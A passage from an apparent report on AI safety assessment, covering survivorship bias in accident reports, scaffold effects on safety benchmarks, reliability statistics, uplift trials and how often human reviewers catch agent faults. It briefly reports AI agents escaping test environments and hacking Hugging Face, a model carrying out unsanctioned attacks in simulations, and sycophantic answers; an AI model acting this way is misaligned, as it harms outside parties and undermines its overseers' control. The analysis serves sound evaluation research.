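Every case in this section became known because something went wrong. When a narrow assessment leaves out nothing important, there is no accident and nobody writes a report. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that all studies of risk reduction have this problem, because the absence of accidents doesn't prove that a system is safe, even though an accident proves that it failed.

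A collection of accidents can be misleading. Suppose assessors draw a narrow boundary for 900 products and a wide one for 100, and 1% of the products in each group have an accident. Nine accidents will then follow narrow assessments and one will follow a wide assessment. Someone who reads only the ten accident reports may conclude that narrow boundaries are dangerous, even though the choice of boundary made no difference to safety. Testing that conclusion would require the accident rate in each group, which none of the reports on the cases in this section provides.

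The AI test reports do give the number of runs. Anthropic found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found ten among 122, or about one in 12. The tests differed in their models, tasks and instructions as well as in their internet access, so the difference in rates cannot be attributed to the boundary. A test could easily miss a problem as rare as the one Anthropic found. The payroll company planned 3,000 runs for one configuration. If harmful runs occurred independently at Anthropic's rate, a batch of that size would contain none about 88% of the time.

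Hindsight is harder to correct for. Before launch, an assessor of the payroll agent might list a hundred outside parties and connections and have time to examine ten. If one of the other ninety then causes an accident, leaving it out will look like an obvious mistake. The best evidence that people could have foreseen a problem is a record made before it happened. Challenger's engineers had given their warnings, and AISI had explicitly weighed the risk of internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. Even these records leave some doubt, because the reports do not give the number of similar warnings that were false alarms.

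The answer also depends on how specifically one describes the missing element. Anyone at OpenAI could have listed the service as a possible route to the internet, though not the specific flaw, which was still unknown. Irregular could easily have missed one obscure website, but trying to load any public page from the test machines would have revealed that they were online. The Ariane partners knew they were omitting the trajectory, but they may not have known that the omission was dangerous.

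In most of the AI reports, organisations described their own failures. The NTSB had no stake in Boeing or Uber, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI, Irregular and AISI each chose what to publish about their own tests. A critic of Irregular's account, quoted by The Record, complained that it gave no dates and no criteria for checking the promised improvements, and that nothing in it was "falsifiable by an outside reader".

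Independent reviewers can help if they are free to follow the evidence. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the Hugging Face intrusion, and they published 91 pages on it. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, although the first signs of trouble dated from May.

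## Experiments that change the software around the model

An experimenter can keep the model and the test questions the same and change only the scaffold, the software around the model. Any systematic difference in the scores comes from the scaffold or from the way the experimenter scored the answers. Researchers published several such comparisons in 2026, and their main figures seem to conflict. In one, the type of scaffold explains 0.5% of the variation in safety results, while in another, changing the scaffold raises one model's score from 62.7% to 99.9%.

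### A scaffold that lost the answer options

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on 2,617 items from four safety benchmarks. TruthfulQA asks questions that many people answer wrongly. BBQ describes a situation involving people from different social groups and asks about them, often without giving enough information for an answer. A combined set from XSTest and OR-Bench checks whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that sound harmful. The sycophancy items ask for an opinion after the user has expressed a view, and an answer counts as safe if the model resists the pressure to agree.

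Each model answered directly and through three simple scaffolds:

- ReAct, a loop in which the model reasons, may call a tool, reads the result and continues;
- a multi-agent scaffold, in which a second copy of the model criticises the answer and the first copy may revise it once;
- map-reduce, in which the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls called workers answer them, and a final call, the reducer, combines the answers.

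After exclusions, Gringras had 60,112 scored answers. Taking all models and benchmarks together, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% for the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% for map-reduce. Map-reduce therefore lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.4 to 8.1. Medical researchers often convert such a difference into a "number needed to harm":

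1 / 0.073 ≈ 13.7, or about 14.

On average, map-reduce produced one more unsafe answer per 14 questions than asking the model directly. An answer counted as unsafe if it was the wrong choice on a benchmark, so the average depends on the mix of benchmarks. Map-reduce produced one extra unsafe answer per 5 questions on TruthfulQA and one per 12 on BBQ, but it raised the score by 8.4 points on XSTest and OR-Bench.

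The main suspected cause is that the scaffold rarely passed the answer options to the workers. TruthfulQA, BBQ and the sycophancy items are multiple-choice tests, but the sub-questions that the models wrote almost never included the options. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found text that looked like answer options in 75 of the 150 original questions, but in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 inputs to the second and 5 of 125 to the third. The workers therefore usually answered open questions, and the reducer, which saw the options, had to turn their answers into a choice.

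Suppose a BBQ-style passage mentions a young man and his grandfather, and the question is which one struggled with a phone. The passage doesn't contain that information, so the correct answer is "cannot be determined". A worker that receives only the sub-question "Who tends to struggle with phones?" might answer "older people", and the reducer might then pick the grandfather. In the experiment, DeepSeek V3.2 chose biased answers to 2.7% of the ambiguous BBQ questions when asked directly and to 28.9% under map-reduce.

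To measure how much of the loss came from the missing options, Gringras gave the options back to every worker, with a note to consider them. Five models answered 200 TruthfulQA and BBQ questions under each arrangement.

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Safe answers, map-reduce | Safe answers, options restored | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
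| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The missing options explain most of the loss for three models, less than half for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. These shares are uncertain because the note may also have helped. Longer reasoning did not cause the loss. When Gringras asked models to reason step by step without splitting the question, their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points.

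The result also shouldn't count against map-reduce in general. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, Gringras's version lost 28 points, while a map-reduce chain in the LangChain framework, whose workers also saw the original question, lost 4. The payroll company could have the same problem if its agent split a bug report between workers and a warning in the report reached only some of them. It could check by reading the text each worker received, which Gringras recommends for any scaffold that delegates work.

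The small average effect of ReAct is very weak evidence about agents that read files and run commands. The models had only a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the prompt, and they called a tool in 3,517 of 14,441 ReAct runs. In the other three quarters, the scaffold made little difference to what the model did.

### How 0.5% and 35.6 points fit together

Gringras reports that the type of scaffold explains 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explains 15.1%. The same data also contain a difference of 35.6 points between two models, so the 0.5% figure does not show that scaffolds hardly matter.

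That 35.6-point difference concerns the 500 sycophancy items. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion in 49.0% of direct answers and 32.2% of map-reduce answers, a fall of 16.8 points. Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%, a gain of 18.8 points. The difference is between these two changes, 18.8 − (−16.8). The two models' scores were closer under map-reduce, 2.4 points apart instead of 38.0.

The two figures are compatible partly because opposite changes in different models cancel when averaged. Across the five models with sycophancy results, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points, so an analysis of the scaffold's average effect finds almost nothing on this benchmark. Statisticians record differences in the scaffold's effect from model to model separately, as an interaction.

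The other reason is that single yes-or-no results vary so much that even a large average effect takes up a small share of the variance. A rough calculation with the four overall rates shows this. Their mean is 73.65%, and their variance around it, written in proportions, is about 0.00086. Individual results with a 73.65% chance of being safe have a variance of

0.7365 × (1 − 0.7365) ≈ 0.194.

Dividing 0.00086 by 0.194 gives about 0.4%, close to the reported share. A scaffold that causes one extra failure in 14 therefore looks negligible as a share of variance. An assessor deciding whether to release a product should ask for the difference in failure rates instead.

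Gringras found that the models' sub-questions might explain why the models moved in opposite directions. Opus 4.6 mentioned the user's politics, values or stated opinions in its sub-questions for 50.4% of items, and Llama 4 did so for 25.8%. Both models agreed with the user more often on those items. Opus resisted in 18.7% of them, compared with 46.0% of the rest. This analysis was exploratory, and the items that prompted such mentions may have been harder to begin with. If the explanation is right, the scaffold's effect depends on how the model fills in a step that the scaffold leaves open, so nobody could predict it from the scaffold's code alone. The 180 transcripts collected by Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest something similar about system prompts.

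### Changed behaviour and changed scoring

A lower safety score can mean that a model behaved worse, that the scaffold garbled the question, or that the scoring program misread the answer. Gringras ran a separate study of question format to learn how much the test itself affects the score. Five models answered 220 questions both with and without answer options.

| Benchmark | With options | Open-ended | Difference |
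|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge, as a comparison) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

A program read the chosen letter from multiple-choice answers, while an AI judge graded the open answers, so the differences in scores reflect changes in both format and scoring. These changes can also affect which model looks best. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 scored highest with options (57.1%) and Opus 4.6 scored highest without them (75.0%).

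Models did better on TruthfulQA when the questions were open-ended, but much worse under map-reduce, even though its workers also received open-ended questions. These results are consistent because the judge in the format study graded the open answer itself, while the reducer in map-reduce had to match the workers' answers to an option the workers had never seen.

Some apparent effects came from the scoring rules alone. The scoring program couldn't read 5.7% of Opus 4.6's map-reduce answers, and Gringras counted these as unsafe. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, Opus lost 14.7 points with that rule and 10.7 without it. An earlier version of the study detected refusals by searching for keywords. Compared with the AI judge used later, this method would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For DeepSeek, the keyword search showed a fall of 14.2 points in one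 measure of how it handles borderline requests, while the AI judge showed a rise of 3.6.

Other results, from tests without answer options, do look like changes in behaviour. Under map-reduce, GPT-5.2 refused fewer harmless requests (37.1%, down from 57.1%), which is an improvement, but Llama 4 refused fewer harmful ones (83.2%, down from 94.4%). An assessor should look at the two kinds of request separately, because a score that combines them can rise while a model becomes more willing to help with harmful requests.

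The critic in the multi-agent scaffold had a different side effect. It raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6% on BBQ questions where the passage gives no answer, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% where the passage does. In another experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls fixed and varied only the instructions for reviewing the answer. Mild instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. Aggressive instructions to look for bias lowered it in all six, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral, partly because models answered "cannot be determined" when the passage gave the answer. Similar instructions to look for misconceptions raised every model's TruthfulQA score. The wording of the instructions in a scaffold can therefore matter more than the scaffold's structure, and a reviewer that looks for one kind of error can introduce another.

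Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and asks for an independent replication. Excluding Opus reduces the average loss under map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6. The benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, agreement with users and refusals, but not hacking, weapons knowledge or deception, so how scaffolds affect those remains an open question.

### Reading the reliability coefficient

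If scores change this much with the test conditions, a buyer may wonder whether one overall safety score can rank models at all. Researchers in educational testing developed a measure for this kind of question, the generalizability coefficient G. In its general form,

G = σ²_signal / (σ²_signal + σ²_error).

The signal variance comes from lasting differences between the things being ranked, such as models. The error variance comes from everything else that can change their order, such as the tester's choice of benchmark or scaffold. If, for illustration, the signal variance were 4 and the error variance 12, G would be 4/(4 + 12), or 0.25. G runs from 0, where the ranking is all error, to 1, where the order would be the same under any comparable conditions. Under the usual assumptions, the square root of G is the correlation between the observed scores and the scores averaged over all such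 conditions.

Gringras estimates that a single score combining the four safety benchmarks has a G of 0.251, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. The 95% confidence interval for G runs from 0.000 to 0.879. At the bottom of that range, the combined score would be useless for ranking. At the top, the correlation would be about 0.94, which most testers would welcome. With only six models and four benchmarks, the experiment is too small to establish whether a combined safety score is reliable. That uncertainty is reason enough not to base a release decision on such a score, because anyone relying on it would need evidence that it works.

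### When more tasks stop helping

A natural response to an uncertain ranking is to run more tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* uses the same theory to work out when this helps, with data on agents' ability to complete tasks rather than on their safety. For a benchmark with n_i tasks and n_a scaffolds, it gives the reliability of a ranking of models as

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_IM/n_i + σ²_MA/n_a + σ²_e/(n_i n_a)).

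Here σ²_M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. σ²_IM reflects models being good at different tasks, σ²_MA reflects models suiting different scaffolds, and σ²_e is the remaining variance. Adding tasks shrinks every error term with n_i in its denominator, but leaves σ²_MA/n_a unchanged.

Suppose the four variances are 1, 2, 1 and 3, in that order (invented numbers). With 50 tasks and 2 scaffolds, the error is 0.04 + 0.50 + 0.03 = 0.57, and the reliability is 1/1.57, or 0.64. An unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability only to 1/1.50, or 0.67. Testing 6 scaffolds on the same 50 tasks would raise it to 0.82.

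The real benchmarks behave much like this example. Most of the nine main ones had results for only two scaffolds, and none had more than three. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimates that adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of their model rankings by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark that already has 300 tasks, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Adding tasks does help when models differ mainly in which tasks they can solve. For ranking models across many kinds of work, spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one would also raise reliability, from about 0.44 to 0.75.

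Rankings of complete agents, each consisting of one model in one scaffold, were more reliable than rankings of models based on the same data, with reliability between 0.935 and 0.994 for agents and between 0.148 and 0.841 for models. A scaffold that suits one model particularly well is a source of error for someone ranking models, but part of the product for someone choosing an agent. The payroll company, which would buy or build a complete agent, can therefore trust a leaderboard of agents more than a claim about which underlying model is best.

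The estimates are imprecise because the analysis included so few scaffolds. For Online-Mind2Web, the agreement between rankings from two different scaffolds has a central estimate of 0.151 and a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. Absolute scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark, which matters because safety decisions usually depend on absolute levels. Even if the company knew for certain which of two agents leaks fewer passwords, both might still leak too many.

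### Three scaffolds on GAIA

GAIA is a benchmark of general assistant tasks that involve searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 of these tasks, with three attempts at each, and fixed the hypotheses before collecting data. One scaffold was a standard ReAct loop. Another had separate roles for planning, acting and rating progress. The third had the model write a plan and then carry it out.

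The gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder of two levels, where it solved 56% of tasks with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. These figures exclude attempts affected by a software defect, in which Anthropic's interface returned an error code that the published client software could not read. Counting those attempts as failures reduces the gap from 28 percentage points to 14. The defect occurred mostly with the two more elaborate scaffolds, so counting it lowers their scores for a reason unrelated to their design, but a company that used the faulty software would have experienced those failures.

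The ReAct scaffold also differed from the other two in its tools. It had a web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor. The 28 points therefore reflect both the loop and the tools. The other two scaffolds shared their tools, so comparing them gives a cleaner test of structure. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, solved 22.6% of the easier tasks with the plan-first scaffold and clearly more with the planner, actor and rater. That difference seems to come from the structure, including its prompts.

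Starace had predicted that better models would depend less on their scaffold. Among Anthropic's models, the opposite happened on the harder tasks, where the strongest model had the largest gap once the defective attempts were removed. GPT-5.5's gap was only 4 points on the easier tasks and 6 on the harder ones, so a scaffold's advantage with one company's models may not carry over to another's. All models ran with extended reasoning turned off, so the results don't show whether a reasoning model would have done some of the planning by itself.

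On the harder tasks, ReAct averaged 22.0 tool calls per attempt, compared with 8.8 for the planner, actor and rater and 6.4 for the plan-first scaffold. But ReAct agents recovered from tool errors least often. When a tool returned an error, they still reached the right answer in 38% of attempts, compared with 57% for the planner, actor and rater and 51% for the plan-first scaffold. Starace suggests that a rater may catch the error, or that a written plan survives a failed step, but did not test either idea.

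### One model, two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the benchmark on 3 September 2026 (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

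The Standard harness and the Provider Adapter differ in what they let the model keep between steps. In the Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other.

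According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than in the Standard harness with reasoning at maximum. On this benchmark, remembering earlier steps improved the score more than thinking longer about each one.

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two settings are also retained reasoning and compaction of long conversations. With both enabled, the model completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI chose the settings and benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own measurement of Astra in September supports the general point.

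Both Astra scores are correct. The 62.7% is comparable with the scores of other companies' models in the same harness, and the 99.9% is what a developer can get by using OpenAI's features for managing context. Many reports, including one by TNW, compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. As TNW later pointed out, Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so part of that gap comes from the change of scaffold and not from the model. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over Sol.

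### Information, time and repeated runs

The experiments so far changed the scaffold as a whole. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, varied five settings separately in coding agents that had to solve four scientific tasks, such as estimating the distance-related redshift of galaxies or predicting how RNA molecules fold. For each task there is a published specialist model, which the agent could find and run. The settings had these levels:

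- information about the task and the specialist model, from nothing extra to a full recipe (4 levels);
- how the agent's reasoning is produced and kept (3);
- how strongly the prompt asks it to check its answer (4);
- time allowed, from 5 to 20 minutes (3);
- size of the underlying model, all from the Qwen3.5 family (3).

This makes 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 configurations for each task. Running each configuration five times on each of the four tasks gives 8,640 runs in the main experiment. Further experiments with other models and an added checking tool bring the total to 18,240.

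Differences between repeated runs of the same configuration accounted for about 54% of the variance in scores, and differences between configurations accounted for the other 46%. These figures cover three of the tasks and only runs that made a genuine attempt, defined as doing clearly better than a trivial answer. If these shares are used as the two variances in the formula for G, a single run measures a configuration's quality with a reliability of about 0.46. Averaging five runs cuts the error variance to a fifth and raises the reliability to roughly 0.81. The payroll company would therefore learn little by trying two system prompts once each and keeping the one that did better.

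This is consistent with the high reliability of agent rankings in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. Those rankings average over dozens or hundreds of tasks, so much of the luck in individual runs cancels out. Variation between runs still matters to a user who needs one task done today.

To compare the settings, Wiedmann and colleagues divided the difference between each setting's best and worst average scores by the typical variation between repeated runs.

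| Setting | Finding gene promoters in DNA | Estimating redshift | Folding RNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 1.93 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| Model size | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.25 |
| Reasoning | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Time | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Request to check the answer | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Information had the largest effect on all three tasks, and also made runs cheaper and the agents' predictions of their own scores more accurate. But the size of an effect depends on how far apart the experimenters set the levels. They compared no information with a complete recipe, but only compared models from the same recent generation. If they had included a much weaker model, model size could have had the largest effect. The ranking also doesn't hold for every model, since time mattered more than information with Claude Sonnet 5.

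The effect of extra time also depended on the size of the model. With more time, all three models finished more often. The large model also scored higher, but the average score of the small and medium models fell, perhaps because they kept following an unproductive approach until they had something to submit.

On the remaining task, multiple-choice questions about astronomy, the agents would have done best without the specialist. The large language model alone answered 96.7% correctly, and the specialist 67.1%. The agents used the specialist in 99.8% of runs and averaged 68.5%. The tool made the model much worse at something it could already do, so testing a model alone can overestimate an agent's abilities as well as underestimate them.

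Asking the agent to check its answer barely changed what it did. The share of runs in which it checked against a reference rose from 19% with no request to 22% with the strongest request, and in about three quarters of runs it checked only the format. When Wiedmann and colleagues added a tool that scored the current answer, checking against a reference roughly tripled, whatever the prompt said. The tool compared the answer with the correct solution, which nobody has in real use, so its effect on scores is a best case. The payroll company could offer a weaker version, such as a command that runs the security tests, and should not assume that a sentence in the system prompt will have the same effect.

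### Which result applies to which product

The figures in these experiments describe quite different things, as the table shows.

| Figure | Configuration it describes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3 points lower | Average of six models in Gringras's map-reduce scaffold, compared with direct use | Safe answers on four benchmarks |
| 35.6 points | Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 in the same scaffold | Difference between two changes in resistance to users' opinions |
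| 28 points | Opus 4.7 without extended reasoning, in two scaffolds with different tools | Harder GAIA tasks solved |
| 62.7% | Astra at maximum reasoning, keeping only its own notes | Performance in unfamiliar games |
| 99.9% | Astra at high reasoning, keeping its hidden reasoning | The same |
| 54% | Qwen3.5 agents in 432 configurations per task | Variance between repeated runs on three scientific tasks |

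Capability is judged by the highest score, as explained earlier, so a lower score in another scaffold would not replace Astra's 99.9%. A developer that wants to show a model cannot do something dangerous should try scaffolds that preserve the model's reasoning and give it good instructions, since both made large differences here.

For safe behaviour, the relevant score is the one from the product's own configuration. A model may resist a user's opinion in its best scaffold but give in to it in the one a customer will use, and its worst score may come from a scaffold that garbles the question. An average over six models might help a regulator decide which types of scaffold to examine, but the payroll company uses only one model. On the sycophancy items, the average change was 0.4 points, but the change for two models out of five differed from that average by more than 16 points.

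In the UK AI Security Institute's September 2026 test, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models did. The institute ran the test with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, so the result does not give the rate for the public product. To measure what this safeguard contributes, a tester would have to run the same simulations with the classifiers on and count the attacks that still succeed.

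The payroll company can't practically test every combination of its settings, but it can test each change it makes. Before moving to a new scaffold, it could run the old and new versions on the same bug reports, several times each, and save the text sent in every call. If the new version leaks more passwords, the engineers should first check whether the instruction not to print them still reaches the call that writes the code. A person should also read a sample of the supposed leaks, in case the scoring program counted a harmless test string as a password. If the instruction arrived and the leaks are real, the new combination of model and scaffold is less safe than the old one, even if both parts did well in other people's tests.

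## Experiments that include the people who use or oversee the system

The experiments in the previous section changed the software around a model and didn't involve users or reviewers. To find out whether a model's score predicts how well people do with its help, researchers have to test the model alone and people using it on the same tasks. Weidinger and colleagues placed such work in their human interaction layer and found few examples in 2023. Researchers have since run several controlled trials with members of the public, laboratory novices and programmers.

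### Medical advice from three chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in the Oxford-led trial *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The three agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

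The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used one language model through a chat window, without knowing which model it was. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants worked through up to two scenarios each, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered, giving 600 answers per group. The answer about conditions counted as correct if at least one condition named was on the doctors' list.

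The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions directly.

| Model | Right course of action, model alone | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned by the model in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

People using these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). An assessor who had seen only how the models scored on their own would have expected the chatbots to help.

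The gap between the models' scores and the users' scores was much larger for naming conditions than for choosing a course of action, where the gap for Llama 3 could be due to chance. The scoring may exaggerate the gap for conditions. Wrong guesses carried no penalty, so a longer list was more likely to contain a correct answer, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. But this can't explain why the control group, scored by the same rule, did better than the people using chatbots.

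### Where the conversations went wrong

Some of the information never reached the models. The models mentioned a relevant condition less often in conversations with participants than when they were given the full scenario. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. In seven of those 16, the participant added more symptoms later.

Participants also left out correct suggestions that the models had made. With GPT-4o, a relevant condition came up in about 394 of the 600 conversations, but fewer than 207 final answers named one, so participants left out a correct suggestion in at least 187 cases. They had no easy way of recognising the correct ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these suggestions were correct. The conditions in participants' answers were only slightly more accurate,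 with 38.7% correct.

Small differences in wording also changed the models' answers a lot. Two people described the same dangerous headache to GPT-4o, with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care. Only one of them had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. A doctor would probably have asked about this, and Bean and colleagues suggest that medical chatbots will need to ask such questions too. A scaffold like Product B's, in the earlier clinical example, might reduce the first loss, but the trial did not test one. Such a scaffold also would not help people choose between the suggestions they receive.

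Standard tests did little to predict these problems. The researchers scored the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. MedQA is a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The two scores were largely uncorrelated across scenarios, so MedQA scores could not be used to identify which scenarios would give users trouble.

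Participants read about an illness they did not have, and a frightened patient might describe symptoms better or worse than they did. The models are also old now. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people using them will also do better.

### Novices in a laboratory

Assessors of dangerous capabilities ask about uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on uplift in a physical laboratory. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work on five tasks whose skills have both peaceful and harmful uses. A random half could use the internet, and the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with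 the safety classifiers switched off. The people who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 participants with models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, but with so few successes the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with a large effect in either direction.

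Other results point to a modest benefit. The group with language models had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in this group than in the other reached the step. An analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that access to the models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect and a lower chance of success. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome they had registered in advance.

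The models' results on written tests would have suggested a larger effect. Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their scores on biology benchmarks, and cite research in which leading models beat experts on such tests. One of the benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test, asks about laboratory methods and troubleshooting. Models have since scored well above experts on it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 52% accuracy on the text-only questions for Beam, a model from late 2026, and 21.1% for human experts.

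In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on written tasks as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). As in the medical trial, the models alone were often more accurate than the people using them. The benefit to novices was still large on these tasks, but it was small or absent in the laboratory trial. The two trials used different tasks and participants, so the physical work may not explain the whole difference. However, participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that they needed to see how things are done.

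Hong and colleagues' result applies to models from mid-2025. Participants had models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 from the start, but GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, and Anthropic's later chemistry exercise with Mythos 5 produced only written plans. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate. A more skilled user or better software might get better results from the same model weights. In the trial itself, participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful, so more practice of the same kind might not be enough to improve results.

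### Reviewers who missed hidden faults

Developers often count a human reviewer as a safeguard. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Whether an assessor can count human review as a safeguard depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. Guessing how people will respond is dangerous, as Boeing's assumption about 737 MAX pilots shows.

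Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured the catch rate with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each person used a coding agent for six short tasks and had to decide when the code was ready to hand over. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent fault, which the checks did not detect, in the other two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

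Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with usable results, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the fault. The easiest was in a billing program that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

The researchers followed each case to see how far the checking got.

| Stage | Cases out of 71 |
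|---|---|
| Did something beyond the compulsory check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults in other ways. Nearly everyone did some extra checking, so a log showing that the reviewer ran tests or asked the agent questions would be weak evidence of whether the review worked. Many people reran an existing example or told the agent to check its own code. In five cases, participants had the revealing evidence but did not see what it meant.

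The reviewers' own confidence was no better a guide. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the fault (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

These rates change the arithmetic for the payroll company, which earlier assumed that its reviewer catches 80% of the errors that get past the filter. At 39%, the share of tasks with an undetected error would be

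0.02 × 0.10 × 0.61 = 0.00122, or about 0.12%,

three times the original 0.04%. With the hardest fault in the experiment, it would be 0.18%. The company shouldn't simply adopt the 39%, because its engineers know their own code and may be more skilled. The seven most experienced programmers in the experiment fixed 57% of the silent faults, while the six beginners fixed 17%. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference.

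Some features of the experiment probably raised the catch rate. Participants saw their results after three tasks, and their success rate then rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may have contributed. Two thirds of the tasks also contained a fault, whereas real reviewers may see dozens of good changes in a row. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people faced the second situation, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the drop as suggestive.

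The unfamiliar code and low stakes may also have lowered it. Some participants said the low stakes gave them little reason to check carefully. This weakness is common in the field, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks.

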